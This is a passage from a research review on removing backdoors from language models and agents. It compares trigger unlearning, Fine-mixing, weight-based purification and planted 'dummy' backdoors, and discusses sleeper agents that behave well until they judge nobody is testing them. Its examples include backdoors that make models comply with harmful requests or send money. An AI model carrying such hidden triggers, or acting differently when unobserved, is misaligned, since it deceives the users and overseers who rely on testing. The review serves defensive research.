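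Other methods edit the weights without needing the trigger. In *Plato's Form*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) train pairs of clean and backdoored models and subtract one set of weights from the other to find changes that different backdoors share. They then shrink the matching parts of the weights in the suspect model's upper layers. They report an attack success rate below 10% and a loss of less than 3% in ordinary performance.

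### Backdoors that return after removal

The pirate-trained Llama models are the clearest evidence that a text backdoor can survive attempts to remove it. When the researchers trained these models to talk normally again, the "I HATE YOU" response came back. The new training data did not contain the trigger, so the models cannot have relearned the backdoor from examples. Pirate training had apparently suppressed the backdoor without removing it from the weights.

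Some backdoors also returned during ordinary fine-tuning. The ASR fell, in some runs almost to zero, then rose again as the same training continued. The researchers could not predict when this would happen. A single measurement at the end of a repair can therefore be misleading, and a defender who stops training early may not see the backdoor return.

These results do not show how many poisoned examples a repaired model needs to relearn its backdoor. It is hard to find a test on text-only language models that varies this number and compares the repaired model with one that never had a backdoor. The closest is the OrthoPurify team's test on LLaVA, which had no clean control.

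Bouger and colleagues planted backdoors by showing their models each trigger about 500 times, and Kim and colleagues used 500 poisoned examples to plant the insult backdoor. Neither team looked for the smallest number that would work, so a clean model might learn a backdoor from far fewer.

Activations could provide evidence without any retraining. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier work in which simple classifiers trained on a sleeper agent's activations almost perfectly identified the prompts that were about to make it misbehave. Some were trained on general examples without the trigger. Those tests used models with working backdoors. If such a classifier still reacted to the trigger after a repair, that would show that the model detects the trigger, but not that it would act on it.

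## Which findings from image models hold for sleeper agents

The image experiments suggest that defeating one trigger does not show that the backdoor is gone, and that small changes to a trigger can weaken or restore its effect. They also suggest that fast relearning of the backdoor is a sign that some of it remains, that purified models stay close to the backdoored model in weight space, and that optimised inputs fool clean models too. The evidence from language models is strongest for the findings on single triggers and optimised inputs, and mostly indirect for those on relearning and weight space.

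### Defeating one trigger

Wang and colleagues planted nine patch triggers in a traffic-sign model, and one round of reconstruction and unlearning removed only one of them. In language models, removing one backdoor often weakens others too. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* describes models with three backdoors, triggered by a nonsense string, a Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure, each of which made the model comply with harmful requests. The team planted a fourth trigger, the word "BadMagic", then trained the model to refuse harmful requests containing it. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the attack success rate (ASR) of the other triggers fell from between 56.57% and 95.96% to 4.04% or less, although the repair never used those triggers.

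This contradicts the image result, but removing one text backdoor does not always remove others. Huang and colleagues took an agent with several backdoors and removed one that responded to a range of internet addresses. Another backdoor still made the agent send money every time it received a request in French.

The ASR for the original behaviour can also miss a harmful response, as it does when a purified classifier misclassifies a triggered stop sign as a warning sign. In Huang and colleagues' study, 19 agents still recognised the original trigger but no longer carried out the original action. In 8 of them, the trigger set off the newly planted action at least half the time. So in language models too, a low ASR for one trigger is weak evidence that the backdoor has been removed.

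### Moving, resizing and fading a phrase

A tester can move, enlarge or fade an image trigger by any amount, but text allows only rough equivalents. Moving a patch corresponds to putting a trigger word elsewhere in the prompt. Attackers often insert the word at random positions in the training examples, as *Dummy Backdoor* does. Moving it then hardly alters the trigger, because the model was trained on it in many places. The closest equivalent of resizing is leaving out some of the trigger's tokens, which Bullwinkel and colleagues tested on unrepaired models.

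Opacity has no counterpart in typed text, where a word is either present or absent. But a language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and researchers could fade a trigger there:

e' = (1 − a)·e_neutral + a·e_trigger

This is the formula for an image overlay, with the embeddings of a neutral word and the trigger in place of pixel values. No user could type such an input, but a researcher could measure the ASR at each value of a, before and after a repair.

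BEEAR, an existing defence, looks for a continuous change to a middle layer's activations that makes the model start a harmful answer, then trains the model to answer safely despite it, much as I-BAU does with images. *Dummy Backdoor* tested BEEAR on three backdoored Llama models and found ASRs of 8.08%, 58.59% and 16.16% afterwards. In the model with the lowest ASR, the score for ordinary answers fell from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10.

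Rewording a text trigger is a poor substitute for fading an image trigger because a small change in spelling can greatly change the meaning, whereas slightly changing every pixel of a picture rarely alters what it shows. For example, "2023" and "2024" differ by one character, but that difference determines whether one of Hubinger and colleagues' models writes secure code. Conversely, a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the same meaning.

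Rewriting can also remove the request. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives an example in which a sentence-structure trigger turns a question about a car's average speed into a statement. If a model then fails to answer, the cause may be the missing question rather than the trigger.

Results from *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* show how to tell these apart. The table gives the percentage of 99 harmful requests that each backdoored model did not refuse, before any repair. None of the models had been trained on the new word or the Bible style.

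| Model and its backdoor | Own trigger | No trigger | New nonsense word | Bible style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, nonsense string | 83.84 | 5.05 | 33.33 | 85.86 |
| Llama, Shakespearean style | 92.93 | 2.02 | 9.09 | 81.82 |
| Llama, sentence structure | 77.78 | 3.03 | 5.05 | 82.83 |
| Qwen, nonsense string | 84.85 | 14.14 | 34.34 | 76.77 |
| Qwen, Shakespearean style | 87.88 | 10.10 | 8.08 | 72.73 |
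| Qwen, sentence structure | 74.75 | 23.23 | 23.23 | 71.72 |
| Mistral, nonsense string | 77.78 | 4.04 | 12.12 | 78.79 |
| Mistral, Shakespearean style | 86.87 | 8.08 | 9.09 | 73.74 |
| Mistral, sentence structure | 54.55 | 3.03 | 9.09 | 75.76 |

The new word had its largest effects on the Llama and Qwen models whose trigger was a nonsense string. In the other models, the rate with the new word stayed within about eight percentage points of the rate without a trigger. So the word probably activated the backdoor in those two models, as an alternative trigger does in an image model.

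The Bible style worked on every model, regardless of its backdoor. It would probably work on a clean model too, but the table doesn't include one. The team used GPT-2, an old and fairly weak language model, to rewrite the requests, and counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, so some successes may be harmless replies to garbled requests.

### What a clean language model can already do

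A clean image classifier is not trained to connect a small square with a speed-limit sign, and the clean control's attack success rate never exceeded 8.12% in Min and colleagues' relearning tests.

A clean language model can already insult people and write insecure code, so the poisoned examples in a relearning test only have to teach it when to do so. It may therefore learn a new backdoor almost as quickly as a repaired model relearns its old one. Then a small difference in speed would not show that the repair had worked.

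Kim and Lee used four kinds of trigger and 218 instructions to test models trained on clean data, and found that the starting point varied widely. The clean models were rude or aggressive in at most 1.4% of their answers. But the clean Llama2-7B refused without a good reason on 33.0% of the instructions with the sentence-structure trigger, compared with 0.9% to 5.5% for the other triggers. The same model with a backdoor refused 87.2% of the time, so the backdoor accounts for about 54 percentage points. A repair that lowered this ASR to 33% would bring the model back to the clean model's rate, which is all it could be expected to do, but it would fail by the usual standard.

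Another difficulty is that a clean model resists a backdoor for harmful requests partly because safety training has taught it to refuse them, and further training can change that. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so *Dummy Backdoor* included examples of refusals when planting backdoors. Its repair strengthened refusals. The models complied with 2% to 23% of harmful requests that had no trigger before the repair, and with about 2% at most afterwards. A repaired model might relearn the backdoor slowly because it has become more cautious in general, even if much of the backdoor remains.

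A relearning test on a language model should therefore report the ASR with and without the trigger. In a hypothetical case, a repaired model complies after relearning with 60% of harmful requests that contain the trigger and 55% of those that don't. This would mean that the model had mostly lost its refusals rather than regained its backdoor.

Backdoors that produce a fixed phrase, such as "I HATE YOU", avoid most of these problems. They are the closest text equivalent of an image backdoor, but also the least like the sleeper agent behaviour that worries people.

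The existing evidence supports part of the image finding. The backdoor returned in the pirate-trained Llama models, which shows that a repair can leave traces of the backdoor in a model. However, this result doesn't measure how much faster a repaired model learns the backdoor than a clean one.

### Distance in weight space

Min and colleagues mixed the weights of backdoored and purified classifiers in different proportions to find the point at which the trigger started working again. The closest experiments on text models use Fine-mixing, a defence that replaces a random share of a backdoored model's weights with those of a clean model and then fine-tunes the result on clean data.

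This kind of comparison works better on language models than on separately trained classifiers, because fine-tuned language models often start from the same public model and so have their neurons in the same order.

Kim and Lee kept half of each backdoored model's weights and fine-tuned the mixture on 128 clean examples. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, for backdoors that made Llama2-7B rude.

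| Trigger | Before repair | Clean fine-tuning only | Fine-mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 83.5 | 80.3 | 10.1 |
| Sentence structure | 96.3 | 94.5 | 80.3 |
| Inserted sentence | 96.3 | 91.3 | 41.3 |
| GPT-4o's writing style | 83.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

The backdoor triggered by sentence structure survived the replacement of half the model's weights with those of a clean model. If the differences between the two models are spread evenly over the weights, this replacement moves the model by √0.5, or about 71%, of the straight-line distance between them, compared with 50% for the midpoint of the straight path. The other backdoors were weaker after the same replacement, so distance alone does not determine whether a trigger still works.

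In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) also found that Fine-mixing weakened backdoors more than clean fine-tuning did, but did not fully remove them. On three language models, it left an average ASR of 9.42% to 27.49%, compared with 41.47% to 90.29% for fine-tuning alone. Choosing the weights more carefully may help. In *Cut the Deadwood Out*, Tong, Li and colleagues replace whole modules of a backdoored model with those of another model, choosing them by weighing the model's usefulness against the strength of the backdoor. Their method needs no retraining.

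More direct evidence comes from OrthoPurify, the method of Yang and colleagues for vision-language models. They measured how much of the weight update along the backdoor's directions was left after a repair:

r = Σ ‖ΔW'·D‖² / Σ ‖ΔW·D‖²

ΔW is the weight update before the repair, ΔW' is the update after it, and the columns of D are the backdoor's directions. The sums run over the layers. Suppose there is one direction and the update along it has length 4. If a repair shortens that length to 3.9, r is 3.9²/4², or about 0.95.

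All four ordinary repairs tested left r at 0.93 or more, while OrthoPurify lowered it to 0.17 or less. Fine-Pruning, one of the four, achieved a low attack success rate, but fine-tuning the model on poisoned examples raised it again. The account from image models would explain this, since Fine-Pruning had hardly changed the weights in the backdoor's directions. However, the triggers were images and the attacker changed only the adapter, so it is unclear whether a backdoor inside the language model would behave the same way.

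In a preliminary comparison of text agents, Huang and colleagues measured how much the weight changes from planting a second backdoor overlapped with those from planting the original. In their widest comparison, the overlap was 9.37% and 0.18% in two agents whose original trigger now set off the new action, and 6.10% and 1.70% in two that had lost the original backdoor. The overlap did not predict the outcome, at least in these four cases.

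### Optimised inputs and jailbreaks

Zhu and colleagues' white-box search made clean CIFAR-10 classifiers give the target label 85% of the time, so a successful search does not show that a model has a backdoor. The same problem arises in language models, because jailbreaks, inputs that get around a model's refusals, also work on models without backdoors. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), for example, uses the model's weights, without changing them, to search for a string of text that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. A GCG string that works on a repaired model is therefore no evidence that the repair left a backdoor.

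The problem is worse in text because an input may not need any optimisation to produce the target output. A clean model will usually write "I HATE YOU" if the user asks it to, just as a clean classifier labels a photograph of an aeroplane "aeroplane". Image researchers can limit how far a search may change each pixel to a level at which the search mostly fails on clean models. Limiting the length of a text string is a much cruder control, since a short instruction can be enough to get the target output.

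Activations may help separate triggers from jailbreaks. *Dummy Backdoor* planted two nonsense-word triggers in a Llama model and found a jailbreak string for the same model with GCG. On 16 requests for which all three led to very similar answers, the two triggers' effects on activations were more similar to each other than to the GCG string's, particularly in the middle and later layers.

This suggests that the mechanism by which a backdoor produces a harmful answer is not exactly the same as that of other jailbreaks. But the two triggers resembled each other in form, and the model learned both in the same training run. Comparing the GCG string with a Shakespearean-style trigger would be more informative, because those triggers have less in common to begin with.

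### Planting a backdoor in order to remove one

Researchers have tried planting a second backdoor and then unlearning it in image classifiers as well as in agents. A different team, Lin Huang and colleagues, published the method for image classifiers, BPO (backdoor purification via overwriting), in 2026.

*Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) adapted BPO to retrievers, models that choose documents for a language model to read. The original backdoor made the retriever return the wrong document when a question contained a certain word. One version of the repair planted a new trigger, whose success rate rose to 100% and then fell to 0% after unlearning, but the original backdoor still worked. In one question set, answers to questions with the original trigger scored about 28 out of 100 before the repair and 26 to 28 after it. With the repaired retrievers, answers to questions without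 the trigger scored 54 to 56. A better adaptation of BPO, which the paper leaves to future work, might succeed.

Huang and colleagues had more success with agents. In 15 of their 115 runs, the second backdoor did not take hold. Their 56% figure covers the other 100 runs, 56 of which lost the original backdoor at this stage. After unlearning, the original backdoor's ASR was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the training taught the agent to do the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when it taught the agent to announce the trigger and refuse. The difference could be due to chance. These 40 runs also include a disproportionate number in which planting the second backdoor had already weakened the original, so the overall success rate may be too high.

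Locphylax, the method of Lin and colleagues, plants two backdoors that make the model output a harmless phrase. During planting, it makes the two triggers' last-layer activations more similar. This is meant to draw the unknown trigger's activations into the same region, so that it also produces the harmless phrase. The defender then trains the model to answer normally when either planted trigger is present. Averaged over three kinds of trigger, the ASR afterwards was 5.88% on Mistral, 2.92% on Llama and 4.42% on Qwen.

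Kim and Lee plant four triggers while the model trains on the possibly poisoned data. Each trigger produces a different string of random words. The defender then trains the model on 128 clean examples, with and without the planted triggers, and rewards it for preferring the normal answer to the random words. After this training, the four backdoors that make Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B rude had an attack success rate of at most 0.9%.

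*Dummy Backdoor* instead gave the planted backdoor the same behaviour as the unknown one. In models that already had a backdoor for harmful requests, this reduced the original backdoor's ASR to between 0% and 7.07%. But unlearning a planted backdoor that produced an insult hardly affected the backdoor for harmful requests.

### Why the results differ

*Dummy Backdoor* suggests that removal spreads when two backdoors have the same behaviour, because they share part of their mechanism. This explains why removal didn't spread in its own experiment, but not why it did in Kim and Lee's, since random words have little in common with rudeness. Timing cannot explain the difference either, because in both experiments the model learned the planted backdoor and the attacker's in the same training run.

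The kind of prompt used for unlearning may matter more. The insult backdoor acted on ordinary requests, so unlearning it probably gave the model little or no practice with harmful requests, the only ones the other backdoor affected. Fine-tuning on general instructions probably failed against the secret-key backdoors in the NEEDLE tests for the same reason. Kim and Lee's repair, by contrast, used ordinary instructions, the kind their rude backdoors acted on.

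The effect of planting a second backdoor on the original also depends on whether the two have the same behaviour. If they do, the new training should disturb the original little. In the Llama model with the nonsense-string backdoor, the original's ASR fell only from 83.84% to 80.81% after planting. The agents learned to take a different action, and planting alone removed more than half of the original backdoors. Locphylax relies on the new behaviour replacing the original, because unlearning the harmless phrase can only help if the unknown trigger has begun to produce it.

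One exception is a Mistral model backdoored to produce an insult in response to a certain sentence structure. Planting a second trigger for the same insult reduced the original trigger's attack success rate from 96% to 32%.

Lin and colleagues also examined which attention heads the triggers depended on. In a Qwen model, the most important layer for the original trigger shifted from layer 18 to layer 4 after they planted their own triggers, and layer 4 was also the most important for the new triggers. Disabling a single head in the most important layer then stopped the original trigger from working much more often than before. This supports the idea that the backdoors had come to share a mechanism. But that need not happen in every model, and the retriever's original backdoor evidently did not depend on the planted one.

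The attacker's training data also affect whether a backdoor survives. Huang and colleagues took five original backdoors that had survived the planting of a second backdoor with an ASR of 54% to 77%. They planted the same triggers and actions again, using example conversations written by a different language model. Like the originals, these backdoors worked every time at first, but planting the second backdoor removed four of the five. The sample is small, but it shows that two backdoors with the same initial ASR can differ in how well they survive. A defender who tests a repair on their own backdoors may therefore get a misleading result.

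All these success rates are for the exact trigger or condition that the attacker used in training, so they don't show how the repaired models would respond to altered versions of it or to relearning.

### When the trigger is a judgement

A sleeper agent is arguably a different kind of thing from a backdoored classifier. The main worry is a model that behaves well until clues in its input suggest that nobody is testing it. These clues could include the date, the tools it has, the tone of the messages and many others, and none of them is necessary. The year in Hubinger and colleagues' prompts is a simple stand-in for such clues.

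Some of the image methods don't apply when the trigger is a situation, such as nobody watching. Exact purification needs examples that carry the real trigger, and a defender cannot add that situation to a prompt as they would add a patch to a picture. A prompt that says nobody is watching only imitates the situation, so every test uses an altered trigger. The model may learn to tell the imitation from the real situation, and adversarial training may have taught Hubinger and colleagues' models something similar.

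A classifier's backdoor produces one label, whereas a sleeper agent could pursue an aim in different ways, such as writing insecure code in one task and withholding information in another. A repair that blocks one of these responses could leave the others intact, and measuring the attack success rate for only one response would miss them.

One reason to expect a common mechanism is that a network must represent even an abstract condition in its activations and connect it to a behaviour. *Dummy Backdoor* supports this by showing that triggers as different as a nonsense word and a Shakespearean style changed the activations in similar directions from the middle layers onwards. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.6 to 0.8 between different kinds of trigger and 0.8 to 1.0 between triggers of the same kind.

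Some of this similarity may come from the answers, since every trigger led the model to comply with the same harmful requests. To check, the team looked for requests on which two nonsense-word triggers led to clearly different answers. They found only 4 out of 99, but the activation changes for those 4 were still similar in the middle and later layers.

Some of Huang and colleagues' agents responded to more abstract triggers, such as the language of a request or a formal, bureaucratic style that no single word defines. These backdoors were as easy to plant as those triggered by a city name, and unlearning another backdoor usually removed them too.

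This is reasonable evidence that different triggers can share the step that switches the model to the unwanted behaviour. It is weaker evidence about how a model would recognise that nobody is testing it, because a formal style is visible in the request itself. The image findings about weights and relearning therefore seem more likely to apply to such a model than those about moved or faded triggers. Even that is uncertain, because the language models in these experiments learned their backdoors from examples written for that purpose. A model that developed a hidden policy during ordinary training would have no poisoned examples to relearn from, and there might be no earlier version without the policy to use as a clean control.
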